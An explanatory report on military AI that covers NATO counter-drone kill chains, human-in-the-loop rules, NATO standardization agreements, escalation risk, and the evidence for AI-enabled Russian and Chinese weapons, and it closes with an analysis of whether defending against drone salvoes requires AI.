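# Defending Against Adversaries' Military AI: Responses, Escalation and Allied Standards

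## What are AI-enabled military systems, and who sets the rules for them?

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor, network or staff tool in which artificial intelligence performs part of the sensing, analysis, decision-making or action. The category includes both a camera that distinguishes drones from birds and a program that drafts a headquarters' daily summary. Russia and China are putting AI into weapons, targeting, electronic warfare and cyber operations, and so are members of NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European countries that have promised to defend one another. NATO members have to decide how much of a decision to use force they will hand to software, and whether they will all set the same limit.

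In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study that the Atlantic Council think tank ran with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) expects AI to matter most in decision-support systems and autonomous platforms. Decision-support systems are software that combines data and suggests targets, warnings or courses of action to a human who decides. Autonomous platforms are vehicles, aircraft and weapons that move, and sometimes attack, with little human supervision. A single air-defence engagement can use both.

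### One drone, from detection to interception

In September 2025, two Dutch F-35 fighters shot down several Russian drones over Poland. *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, a September 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, describes a steady increase in such incursions over the previous 18 months. Suppose the next drone is a Geran, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. It covers about three kilometres a minute. If radar first detects it 30 kilometres from a fuel depot, the defenders have about ten minutes, minus the time an interceptor needs to reach it. The remaining time is the decision window, which runs from the warning to the last moment at which a response would still work.

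The defenders must complete the kill chain within that window. The kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to identifying it, deciding, striking and checking the result. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) reported on NATO trials of such a chain in Latvia in October 2026. Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale, who oversees capability development at the NATO command that ran the trials, gave its steps as "sense, connect, understand, decide, and act".

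People do little of the detecting. Radars, microphones and thermal cameras constantly pick up birds, weather and light aircraft, and a classification model (software trained to sort signals into types) can discard most of those signals. The human decision comes earlier, when someone sets the alarm threshold. If the threshold is too high, the system misses a low-flying drone, and if it is too low, there are so many false alarms that operators stop believing them.

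The track then has to reach someone who can act on it, possibly in another country's military. At the Latvian trials, a hydrogen-filled airship carried sensors and relayed data for the forces below. The US Army wants to go further, and *US Army, European allies weaving 'nation-to-nation kill web' on NATO's eastern flank* (Adamowski, 2026) quotes Major General Christopher Norrie on the aim: "One kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank." Such a web pools data from many countries' sensors, drones and satellites, so target data does not have to follow one fixed line from sensor to shooter.

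Identifying a drone is difficult. Some of the drones that enter NATO airspace carry warheads, some are decoys, and RUSI notes that a few are stray Ukrainian drones. Even for the September 2025 shoot-down, its account leaves open whether the drones were Gerans or Gerberas, a cheaper type that Russia uses largely as a decoy. A classifier therefore gives its answer as a probability. A prediction model can extend the track and estimate where the drone is heading, and a decision-support system can show both results on a map with a list of options. One such system is Maven Smart System, from the US company Palantir. Army Times' *How the US Army, NATO are creating a new eastern flank deterrence* (2025) reports that the US Army and its NATO partners were already bringing it into their work on the eastern flank. An officer still has to decide whether to trust the system's output, and the danger is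 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The next step is to decide whether to jam the drone, send an interceptor, call a fighter, or let it go. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* reported in August 2026 that NATO's planned frontier defence, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, calls for sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres of border with Russia and Belarus. AI would detect and track intruders and fly the drones, but a human operator would have the final say on a strike. Major Ben Schiff, the US Army product manager for the initiative's data network, said the flying would be automated because "we don't have a million pilots".

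The operator might send an interceptor drone such as Merops, a low-cost system that the US Army rushed to NATO partners after earlier incursions. Newdick (2026), in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*, reports that Merops then became a program of record, meaning a regular line in the Army's purchasing plans, in 142 days. If an interceptor steers itself, the human role in the strike may end at launch.

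A drone can stay in the air after it is hit. In Latvia, a thermal camera showed a stand-in for a Shahed-136 still gliding down after its interception. Software can keep the camera on such a target and estimate where it will land, but a person or a system has to judge whether it needs a second shot.

Only parts of this chain are in service. The Latvian events were experiments, and the 2025 shoot-down used crewed fighters. The initiative's first counter-drone capability is expected in 2027, according to *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026).

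### In the loop and on the loop

In the engagement just described, a human is in the loop, which means nothing fires until a person approves that particular shot. With a human on the loop, the system engages whatever meets its criteria unless a supervisor stops it. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, adds a third arrangement, off the loop, in which people have no control at all. The choice between in and on the loop may hardly matter for one Geran, since there are minutes to spare. It matters more when fifty arrive together, because a single operator who must approve fifty shots in ten minutes has twelve seconds for each.

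A commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, objects to the vocabulary of loops because it implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack (nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight). It argues for focusing instead on the judgement of the person who authorises force before the weapon is launched. That is a fair description of how armed forces work, but it loses the useful distinction between a commander who switches on a battery in the morning and an operator who approves each shot. Both exercise judgement, but they can catch different mistakes.

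The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An on-the-loop battery could meet that requirement and still break another country's rule that a human approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that diplomatic forums have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, while the American categories are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

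A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the American directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* came out in August. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the "human judgment" requirement into law.

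### Four kinds of rule

People arguing about "AI standards" often conflate rules that serve different purposes. A technical standard sets how data are formatted, so that a Polish radar's track appears on an American screen at the right place and height. The Wikipedia article *Standardization agreement* gives the example of ADatP-34, a NATO publication that catalogues the standards for the alliance's information and communication systems.

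NATO has adopted six principles for AI, each naming a quality that every system must have. One of them, governability, means among other things that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An engineer cannot test a drone against that definition alone. Reynolds and Atalan argue in CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* that each principle needs detailed guidance from NATO before people can apply it.

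Doctrine is how forces plan to fight. The eastern flank initiative is either doctrine or a concept that may later become doctrine. *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), a conversation with the US officer who led its development, presents it as deterrence by denial, which means persuading Russia that an attack would fail. The approach relies heavily on large numbers of affordable and autonomous systems. Training is already under way. Ruitenberg (2026), in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, watched Latvian troops practise holding a "kill zone" with unmanned systems.

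Rules of engagement determine when a crew may shoot, including whether it may fire at a drone that is still over Belarus and whether it must first establish that the drone carries a warhead. The U.S. Department of Defense lists these rules separately from its requirements on human judgement and on AI ethics. A crew can therefore lack permission to fire an interceptor that meets every technical standard and principle.

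### How a STANAG takes effect

NATO's main instrument for common standards is the standardization agreement, or STANAG, in which member countries undertake to implement a standard. The STANAG itself is a cover document for that standard. Under the NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022), the standard can cover anything from equipment to doctrine, such as a message format or a way of fighting. It must support interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to exchange data and act together. For useful equipment practices that do not affect interoperability, NATO has a non-binding recommendation, the STANREC.

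The process begins with a high-level order, such as a summit decision, or with a proposal from any interested party. A working group drafts the text, and the Standardization Office sends it to member governments. Each country can ratify and implement the agreement now or later, with or without reservations. It can also refuse to ratify or decline to take part. If the replies meet criteria that the responsible committee set in advance and nobody objects, the Office asks members for permission to promulgate the agreement. Ten working days of silence count as consent. The agreement enters into force when the Office's director promulgates it, or on a common later date if everyone has to switch at once.

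After a STANAG enters into force, each country still has to rewrite its own manuals, software and purchasing plans. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes members doing so according to national priorities. Countries report their own progress and may revise their answers at any time, and those that missed the deadline can reply after promulgation. NATO keeps the ratifications in a database. For any future STANAG on military AI, those entries, including any reservations, would be more informative than the agreement's existence.

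### Who decides what

No NATO body can order a member to ratify an agreement. The North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Governments keep control of their AI policies and their forces, even when they place some of those forces under a NATO commander. The Council approves the rules of engagement for a NATO operation, and countries can add restrictions for their own troops.

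In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), Steven Hill, NATO's former legal adviser, explains that NATO practises "legal interoperability": it expects each member to follow the law that applies to it, rather than one common body of law. Hill also foresaw that some allies might regard AI-accelerated action as a way round the Council's political control. NATO had no agreed AI policy then. It has since adopted a strategy and the six principles, but Reynolds and Atalan point out that it has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards.

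The European Union shares 23 of its 27 members with NATO and has no army. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Union's tools are funding and regulation. The European Defence Fund, for example, pays for joint research and development. The Union's AI Act excludes military uses, but an image-recognition model sold to both ports and air forces is harder to classify. Reynolds and Atalan expect the Act to apply to many such dual-use systems.

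The United States is NATO's strongest member and, for the EU, an outside partner. The drone example shows its influence, since Merops, Maven and the eastern flank concept are American in origin and NATO's top commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, is American. Grynkewich met the European Parliament's defence committee in September 2026. A week later, The Straits Times' *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (2026) reported that he was preparing a strategy to defeat a Russian attack on the eastern flank quickly by combining drones and AI with traditional forces. However, the United States cannot ratify a STANAG for Poland or decide on its own when a Dutch pilot may fire.

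### Escalation, intended and otherwise

Whoever writes the rules for military AI, Moscow will decide for itself what an attack means. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing an important threshold. By this definition, one downed aircraft may be an escalation, while a week of heavier shelling may not be if nobody treats it as a change.

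Morgan and colleagues distinguish escalation by how it comes about. Escalation is deliberate if a government bombs the drones' launch site inside Russia, knowing how Moscow will take it. It is accidental if an interceptor strays over the border and hits a village. It is inadvertent if one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to see the action as crossing a threshold. For example, a NATO battery might shoot down a Geran while it is still over Belarus, under rules that the battery's own government considers purely defensive. Minsk and Moscow may conclude that this was an attack on Belarus, even though nobody intended one.

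Morgan and colleagues count China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950 among the most significant real cases of inadvertent escalation. United Nations forces had expelled the North Korean army from the South and continued northwards. American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would enter the war, but did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Two more years of fighting followed. For decades, historians assumed that the trigger was the UN advance towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, but later work in Chinese records suggests that it was the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south. American commanders had to guess at this threshold during the campaign.

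Threats cannot deter inadvertent escalation, because the side responsible does not know it is choosing to escalate. Morgan and colleagues recommend working out where the adversary's thresholds lie and stating one's own plainly. Preventing accidental escalation requires training, discipline and sound rules of engagement. An AI-enabled battery with a human on the loop can cause escalation that does not fit neatly into either category. If it fires within limits a commander set that morning, but at something the commander would have left alone, the shot is partly a mistake and partly the result of deliberate policy. Knowing the adversary's thresholds would help prevent such a shot only if someone had built them into the battery's settings.

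## What AI-enabled systems do Russia and China use?

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale as of June 2025. Some drones could already lock on to and follow a target that an operator had picked, but drones that find and pick their own targets were still being tested. Since then, target lock-on has become ordinary equipment on cheap Russian drones, and Ukrainian officials have attributed three civilian deaths to drones picking their own targets. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence on its systems comes from exercises, purchases and official plans.

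### Drones that finish the attack alone

The most common use of AI in Russian weapons is terminal guidance, which steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. On the Molniya, a small winged drone made of foam and plywood, an operator watches the video feed and locks on to a target. An onboard computer then tracks the target as a high-contrast, moving patch of the picture, without identifying it as, say, a tank or a van. The computer keeps correcting the flight path, so the drone can continue its attack if jamming cuts the radio link.

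Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has some such function. This CSIS study draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The Molniya initially cost about $300, and Russia reportedly launched some 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025. That month it also launched about 400 Lancets, older attack drones that cost around $50,000 each.

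The Lancet's record is less clear. Russia began using it with machine vision in the second half of 2023, and ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has since advertised better target recognition and credited Lancets with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in that video looked human-piloted. But a Lancet operator has described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA also offers for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting wildfires. The Lancet therefore seems to have a homing function that soldiers use, though nobody outside Russia can say how often it is responsible for a hit.

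### Drones that choose the target

The V2U is the Russian weapon most likely to need no operator after launch. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. Its camera sends images to a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics. The computer reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available neural network for finding objects in images, to search for vehicles, infrastructure and people.

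Early V2Us also had a mobile-phone modem. ISW's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) reports a Ukrainian finding that an operator could use the modem to pilot the drone remotely by video. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other communications link. Bondar concludes from this evidence that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, which seems right for the later version.

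In the most alarming story about the V2U, from May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. V2Us still carried modems at that point, so an operator may have redirected them. The claim that V2Us fly as a swarm, coordinating their own movements as a group, is an inference. Bondar suggests that the drones use their cameras to track one another by the distinctive markings on their wings, but adds that this is unconfirmed.

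ISW's June 2025 paper described what appears to be the same drone, with reported launches of 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six, which ISW treated as tests. If that figure was accurate, Russia was launching 900 to 1,500 a month, at least twice the number of Lancets it launched that September.

A better-documented case came on 6 July 2026, when a small drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators examined debris from this and other attacks on the city and found that the drones had Nvidia modules and no antennas, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The memory was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks.

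The headline overstates the findings, because people had chosen the petrol station and the software's task was to choose what to hit once the drone arrived. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The drone also failed to get round a building next to the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Bondar told the Times that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. She had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in her own study three months before the strike, so probably only the quality of the documentation is new.

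ISW's verdict is therefore only partly out of date. Simple homing has reached mass production. Drones that select their own targets have gone from suspected trials to well-evidenced use in combat, but there is no sign that most Russian drones can do this.

### Jamming, navigation and the Geran

Ukrainian jamming is a major reason for Russia's interest in onboard AI. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Geran drones in some night attacks. A drone that can recognise the ground beneath it and pick its own target needs neither a satellite signal nor a radio link, so there is no signal to jam. Most published finds concern AI used to get round jamming. AI that controls Russia's own jammers would be harder to detect, because jammers usually stay on their own side of the front.

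Much of the Geran's resistance to jamming involves no AI. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that the drone's satellite antennas grew from four elements in 2023 to sixteen in 2025. Each added element lets the receiver cancel one more source of interference. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) also lists a new seeker that lets the Geran-2 home in on the emissions of air-defence radars, as anti-radar missiles have done for decades.

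The Geran has moved towards more human control. The first Gerans flew a fixed route to fixed coordinates. From the summer of 2025 Russia fitted them with radios that pass signals from drone to drone, and by early 2026 every Geran series had these radios. An operator in Russia can now watch live video from a Geran over Ukraine and redirect it. The Geran is the mainstay of Russia's long-range campaign. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* counts more than 38,000 long-range drones and decoys launched between January and November 2025.

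Accounts of the newest model, the jet-powered Geran-4, conflict. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* describes it as a machine-vision drone that detects and strikes targets on its own, while CSIS attributes its gains to a stronger airframe and a more powerful engine. Ukrainian intelligence has recovered a Chinese camera with built-in computer vision from a Geran-4, but a remote pilot could also use such a camera. *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month* (Aris, 2026) reports that Russia makes about 3,000 of the Geran-4 and its sister model, the Geran-5, each month. If Frontliner is right, autonomous targeting has already reached large-scale production, but the evidence so far does not establish that.

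### Disinformation and cyber operations

On 15 June 2026, videos appeared of soldiers holding Russian flags in and around Kostyantynivka, a contested town in eastern Ukraine. The same day, the Russian defence ministry claimed to have captured Dovha Balka, a nearby village. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 15, 2026* (2026) gives reasons to suspect that AI generated the flag videos, and a Ukrainian corps commander alleged that it did. Fake flag-raising videos have a direct military use because analysts and journalists rely on such footage to locate the front line.

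The case for Russian AI in cyber operations is more circumstantial. Russian developers build military and government software on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Bondar names the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judges that Chinese AI systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Russia's hackers can therefore get suitable tools, but that doesn't prove they used them in a given attack.

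### Russian projects that have not reached the front

The manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021. Its Grom, a large combat drone, was supposed to direct up to ten smaller drones called Molniya (unrelated to the foam and plywood drone of the same name) and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2024 the Grom was still in development, and Bondar found no public evidence that such a swarm had flown in combat. Ukrainian soldiers had not seen one either. Russia readily sends half-finished weapons to the front, so the swarm's absence is fairly good evidence that it does not work yet. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

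The developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system, tested it in June 2024 and announced mass production in May 2025.

Russia has become less ambitious about using AI in headquarters. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that Moscow no longer prioritizes a single automated command system for all its forces and is gradually moving towards software that meets battlefield needs.

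### China: exercises, purchases and plans

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its goal "intelligentized" warfare. It expects the next military revolution to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing into joint operations. The US Department of Defense's latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes the PLA as "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts" for this. The assessment, which came out in December 2025 and mostly covers 2024, lists Chinese investment in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision-making assistance, cyber operations and information campaigns.

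The Pentagon also reports that the PLA increasingly uses AI and unmanned systems in exercises and training. That wording could equally describe a swarm or a dozen drones with a pilot each. Some Chinese hardware has appeared only on display, such as the Feilong-300D, a Shahed copy that China unveiled at an air show in 2024. USCC's *China Bulletin, March 4, 2026* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a PLA surveillance drone that spent four minutes over Taiwan-controlled Pratas Island in January 2026, and another operation in which a drone disguised its transponder signal. Both operations are informative about Chinese intentions towards Taiwan, but they don't show that China used AI, because a remotely piloted aircraft could have carried out either one.

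Procurement records provide more recent and more specific evidence. Two committees of the US House of Representatives examined them in a November 2026 report. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a short summary of news agency reporting, the PLA uses models including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training. It practises "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, which are closed networks built for rehearsing attacks and defence. The records also cover medical record-keeping and work with Chinese models on isolated internal networks, where the PLA has explored using them to write software and run AI agents. Open-weight models suit a military because the developer cannot monitor or switch off a model once the military has downloaded it.

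For decision support, the most concrete evidence is a tender for servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The tender does not show whether the servers arrived, or whether the models would summarise messages for staff officers or recommend targets to a commander. Only recommending targets would put AI close to a decision to use force.

Besides using Chinese models, the PLA's researchers have reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Reuters). According to the Pentagon, China in 2024 still trailed the West in the most advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and was looking for workarounds.

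The table below sorts these systems by the strongest public evidence for each.

| System or use | Group | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Russia: Molniya homing | Used in combat | How many have more advanced software |
| Russia: Lancet homing | Used in combat | How often a human steers to the end |
| Russia: V2U target selection | Used in combat | Early versions also allowed remote control |
| Russia: target selection at Zaporizhzhia | Used in combat | Experimental; Ukrainian officials read the code |
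| Russia: AI-generated battlefield videos | Used in the war | ISW suspects this but has not proved it |
| Russia: Tyuvik | Tested | Scale of production |
| Russia: Grom and its swarm | Announced | Whether it works at all |
| China: AI models in cyber training | Exercised | Use in real operations |
| China: AI and unmanned systems in drills | Exercised | Degree of autonomy |
| China: AI servers for a command system | Announced | Delivery and purpose |
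| China: "intelligentized" joint force | Announced | Doctrine still unfinished |

### Why the estimates are uncertain

Neither country publishes what it spends on military AI. Even China's total military spending is disputed. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* covers a December 2026 estimate by a Washington consultancy that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States. An error in that total could be larger than the entire budget of an AI programme. Russia publishes AI targets, including a plan to reach one exaflop of computing capacity by 2030, about fourteen times its starting point. But it presents them mostly as civilian goals, and its draft AI law exempts defence altogether.

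Manufacturers exaggerate, as Kronshtadt did, because they want contracts. Ukrainian officials, who supply most of the physical evidence on Russian weapons, want tougher sanctions. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine called for them in August 2026 when it announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71 cruise missile. That is no reason to doubt the find, and in the Zaporizhzhia case Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were genuine.

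Defence Intelligence of Ukraine wrote only that the module's presence in the S-71 "may indicate" the use of AI. The same computer could match terrain, clean up a video picture or choose a target, and finding out which would require reading its software. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported in November that Jetson Orins had been found in several types of Russian strike weapon. The number of weapons known to carry a suitable computer is therefore growing faster than the number whose software anyone has read.

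It is hard to tell from a drone's wreckage whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled. An antenna shows only that someone could have been controlling it. The first Shahed with an AI module, which Frontliner dates to June 2025, also had radio control. A missing antenna rules out a radio pilot, but the drone may have used the older method of flying to fixed coordinates. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could learn more only because Russia had left the memory unencrypted, which it can easily correct. Their sample is also skewed, because a drone that works properly destroys much of the evidence and the best specimens are those that failed to explode. Investigators cannot calculate a hit rate from these specimens, however many they collect.

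### What allied planners can infer

NATO planners can safely assume that jamming the radio link will not reliably stop a cheap Russian drone in the last part of its attack. They can also assume that sanctions will not keep Russia from getting the computers these drones need. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars and is available from resellers. The one in the S-71 dates from March 2025, long after the West restricted such exports. In Bondar's sample of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, American companies account for 57 per cent of the processors.

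The evidence is also reasonably firm that these systems change quickly. The V2U lost its modem within about four months, and the Geran's antenna was redesigned several times in 2025. A year-old threat assessment may describe a weapon that no longer exists in that form, and the Pentagon's account of Chinese AI is closer to two years old.

Planners cannot work out what share of Russian drones select their own targets. Counting airframes does not help, because the drones that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia include Molniyas, which normally carry only simple homing. A crew watching a drone approach cannot see which software it carries. If a Geran crosses into Poland, observers cannot tell from its shape whether an operator has just steered it there or it is drifting off a route programmed hours earlier, and the two cases call for different judgements about Moscow's intentions.

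The gap is wider for China. The PLA is studying both sides' use of AI in Ukraine, so its planners know what worked there, but Russia's experience does not necessarily apply to a seaborne invasion or blockade of Taiwan. The procurement records show that Chinese officers want AI in cyber units and command posts, but the PLA itself probably does not know how well it would perform against an opponent who is jamming, deceiving and shooting back.

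## Does defending against AI require using AI?

The best-known case for answering AI with AI comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials that the US Congress set up in 2018. NSCAI's 2021 *Final Report* argues that human operators cannot keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks without help from AI-enabled machines. It calls facing an adversary that uses AI without having AI oneself "an invitation to disaster". In its opening letter, NSCAI's chair and vice chair wrote that defenders would need "ubiquitous AI capabilities".

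The commissioners included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, companies that sell computing services to the US military, so it is worth checking how much of the argument holds. It needs four premises:

- Adversaries will use AI to attack at machine speed.
- People without AI cannot decide fast enough to stop such attacks.
- Slow decisions are what lets attacks through. The Commission takes this for granted.
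- The defenders' own AI works, and does not create weaknesses worse than those it removes. The Commission knew this was uncertain. It warned that operators would not use systems that routinely failed to work as designed, and that unchecked use of AI-enabled weapons around the world could make unintended escalation more likely.

### Where the speed comes from

Russia's drones have become much faster since 2021, mainly because some now have jet engines. Faster drones can cut the time that Ukraine's mobile fire groups (gun crews on trucks) have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Russia also sends more drones, because it has kept adding assembly buildings at its main drone factory.

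Neither change required AI on board. A gun crew with six seconds to respond faces the same problem whether or not the drone carries AI. Onboard AI does make the drone more resistant to jamming. The Commission's premise fits cyberattacks better, because the attacker's speed there does come from software.

### Sixty drones in 200 seconds

An invented example helps to separate slow decisions from the other reasons drones get through. Sixty drones fly at 50 metres a second, or 180 km/h, which is close to the speed of the early models reported in *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (Mukhina, 2026). A radar detects them all 10 kilometres away, which leaves 200 seconds before they arrive. Each crew deals with one drone at a time and needs 20 seconds to identify it, choose a weapon and approve the shot. Four crews can therefore deal with ten drones each, and the remaining 20 get through.

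Now suppose software cuts the time per decision to 4 seconds by sorting the tracks and proposing a weapon for each one. A crew then has time for 50 drones, and two crews could handle all 60. But if the defenders have only 45 interceptors, at least 15 drones still get through, however fast the crews decide.

The number of drones a defense can stop is the smallest of three numbers: the drones that sensors detect in time, the drones that crews have time to decide on (crews × window ÷ seconds per decision), and the interceptors that hit. The table uses the same invented salvo and assumes that every interceptor hits.

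| Case | Window | Crews | Drones they have time for | Interceptors | Minimum that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided crews | 200 s | 4, at 20 s each | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| AI-assisted crews | 200 s | 2, at 4 s each | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| AI-assisted, short of interceptors | 200 s | 2, at 4 s each | 100 | 45 | 15 |
| Unaided, detection at 20 km | 400 s | 4, at 20 s each | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Unaided, against jet drones | 60 s | 4, at 20 s each | 12 | 60 | 48 |
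| AI-assisted, against jet drones | 60 s | 4, at 4 s each | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Detecting the drones at twice the distance helps as much as halving the time per decision, and it doesn't require AI. Hills and buildings often hide low-flying drones 20 kilometres away, which is one reason to put sensors in the air, as NATO did with an airship at its trials in Latvia.

AI helps most in the jet cases, where the assumed speed is 600 km/h, the top speed given in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*. It also helps more against slow drones than the table suggests, because interceptors take time to arrive. If each interceptor needs 80 of the 200 seconds to reach its target, four unaided crews have time for only 24 drones, while two AI-assisted crews still have just enough time for all 60.

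Software can also save ammunition by recognising decoys. If 20 of the 60 drones are decoys and a classifier identifies every one, 45 interceptors are enough for the 40 that carry warheads. If it also mistakes one armed drone in ten for a decoy, four armed drones get through without being shot at.

Cost limits defenders when they have a weapon that works but cannot afford to keep firing it. If stopping the last 15 drones takes 15 missiles at a hypothetical $1 million each, the attacker may be able to repeat the raid the next night, when the defenders may not be able to afford another 15 missiles.

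### What lets drones through in Ukraine

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, claimed on 6 December 2026 that his forces intercept 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, and at least 80 per cent of jet-powered ones. According to President Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of 2,730 jet drones in September (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

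The figure for ordinary Shaheds is evidence against the claim that people cannot keep up. Ukraine adapted its cheap interceptors from racing drones that a pilot flies by video, and RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* describes a rush to find enough people to crew them. With enough crews, good radar data and tolerable weather, human pilots could deal with propeller-driven drones. This evidence is limited because some interceptors already steer themselves and official counts mix armed drones with decoys. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) gives a single total of 4,455 for both.

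The gap between Russian drone launches and Ukrainian interceptions widened from June, as Russia launched more jet drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) puts jet drone launches at about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine's interception rate has since recovered, but the number of jet drones getting through has hardly fallen. About 1,200 got through in September, and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts 255 in one week of late November, a rate of about 1,100 a month.

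Slow decisions explain little of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a machine-gun crew near Kyiv in the autumn who saw a jet drone appear on a tablet and ran outside, but the drone was already beyond reach. Their bullets could not have matched its speed or height anyway. Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically flew at 300 to 400 km/h. Many of its F-16 fighters, which can catch jet drones, were awaiting repair. Drapatyi says F-16s have downed 40 per cent of all jet drones and admits problems with the supply of their air-to-air missiles.

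The shortage of fast interceptors began with a failure to prepare. According to RUSI, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms saw in early 2025 that Russia was about to switch to jet-powered drones, but nobody acted on their warnings. Eight Ukrainian manufacturers claimed last winter that their interceptors were ready for the new drones, but Mukhina (2026) reports in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* that they were not.

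Ukraine's missiles can still stop jet drones, but *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) argues that these drones threaten the cheap layer of defence that keeps the whole system affordable.

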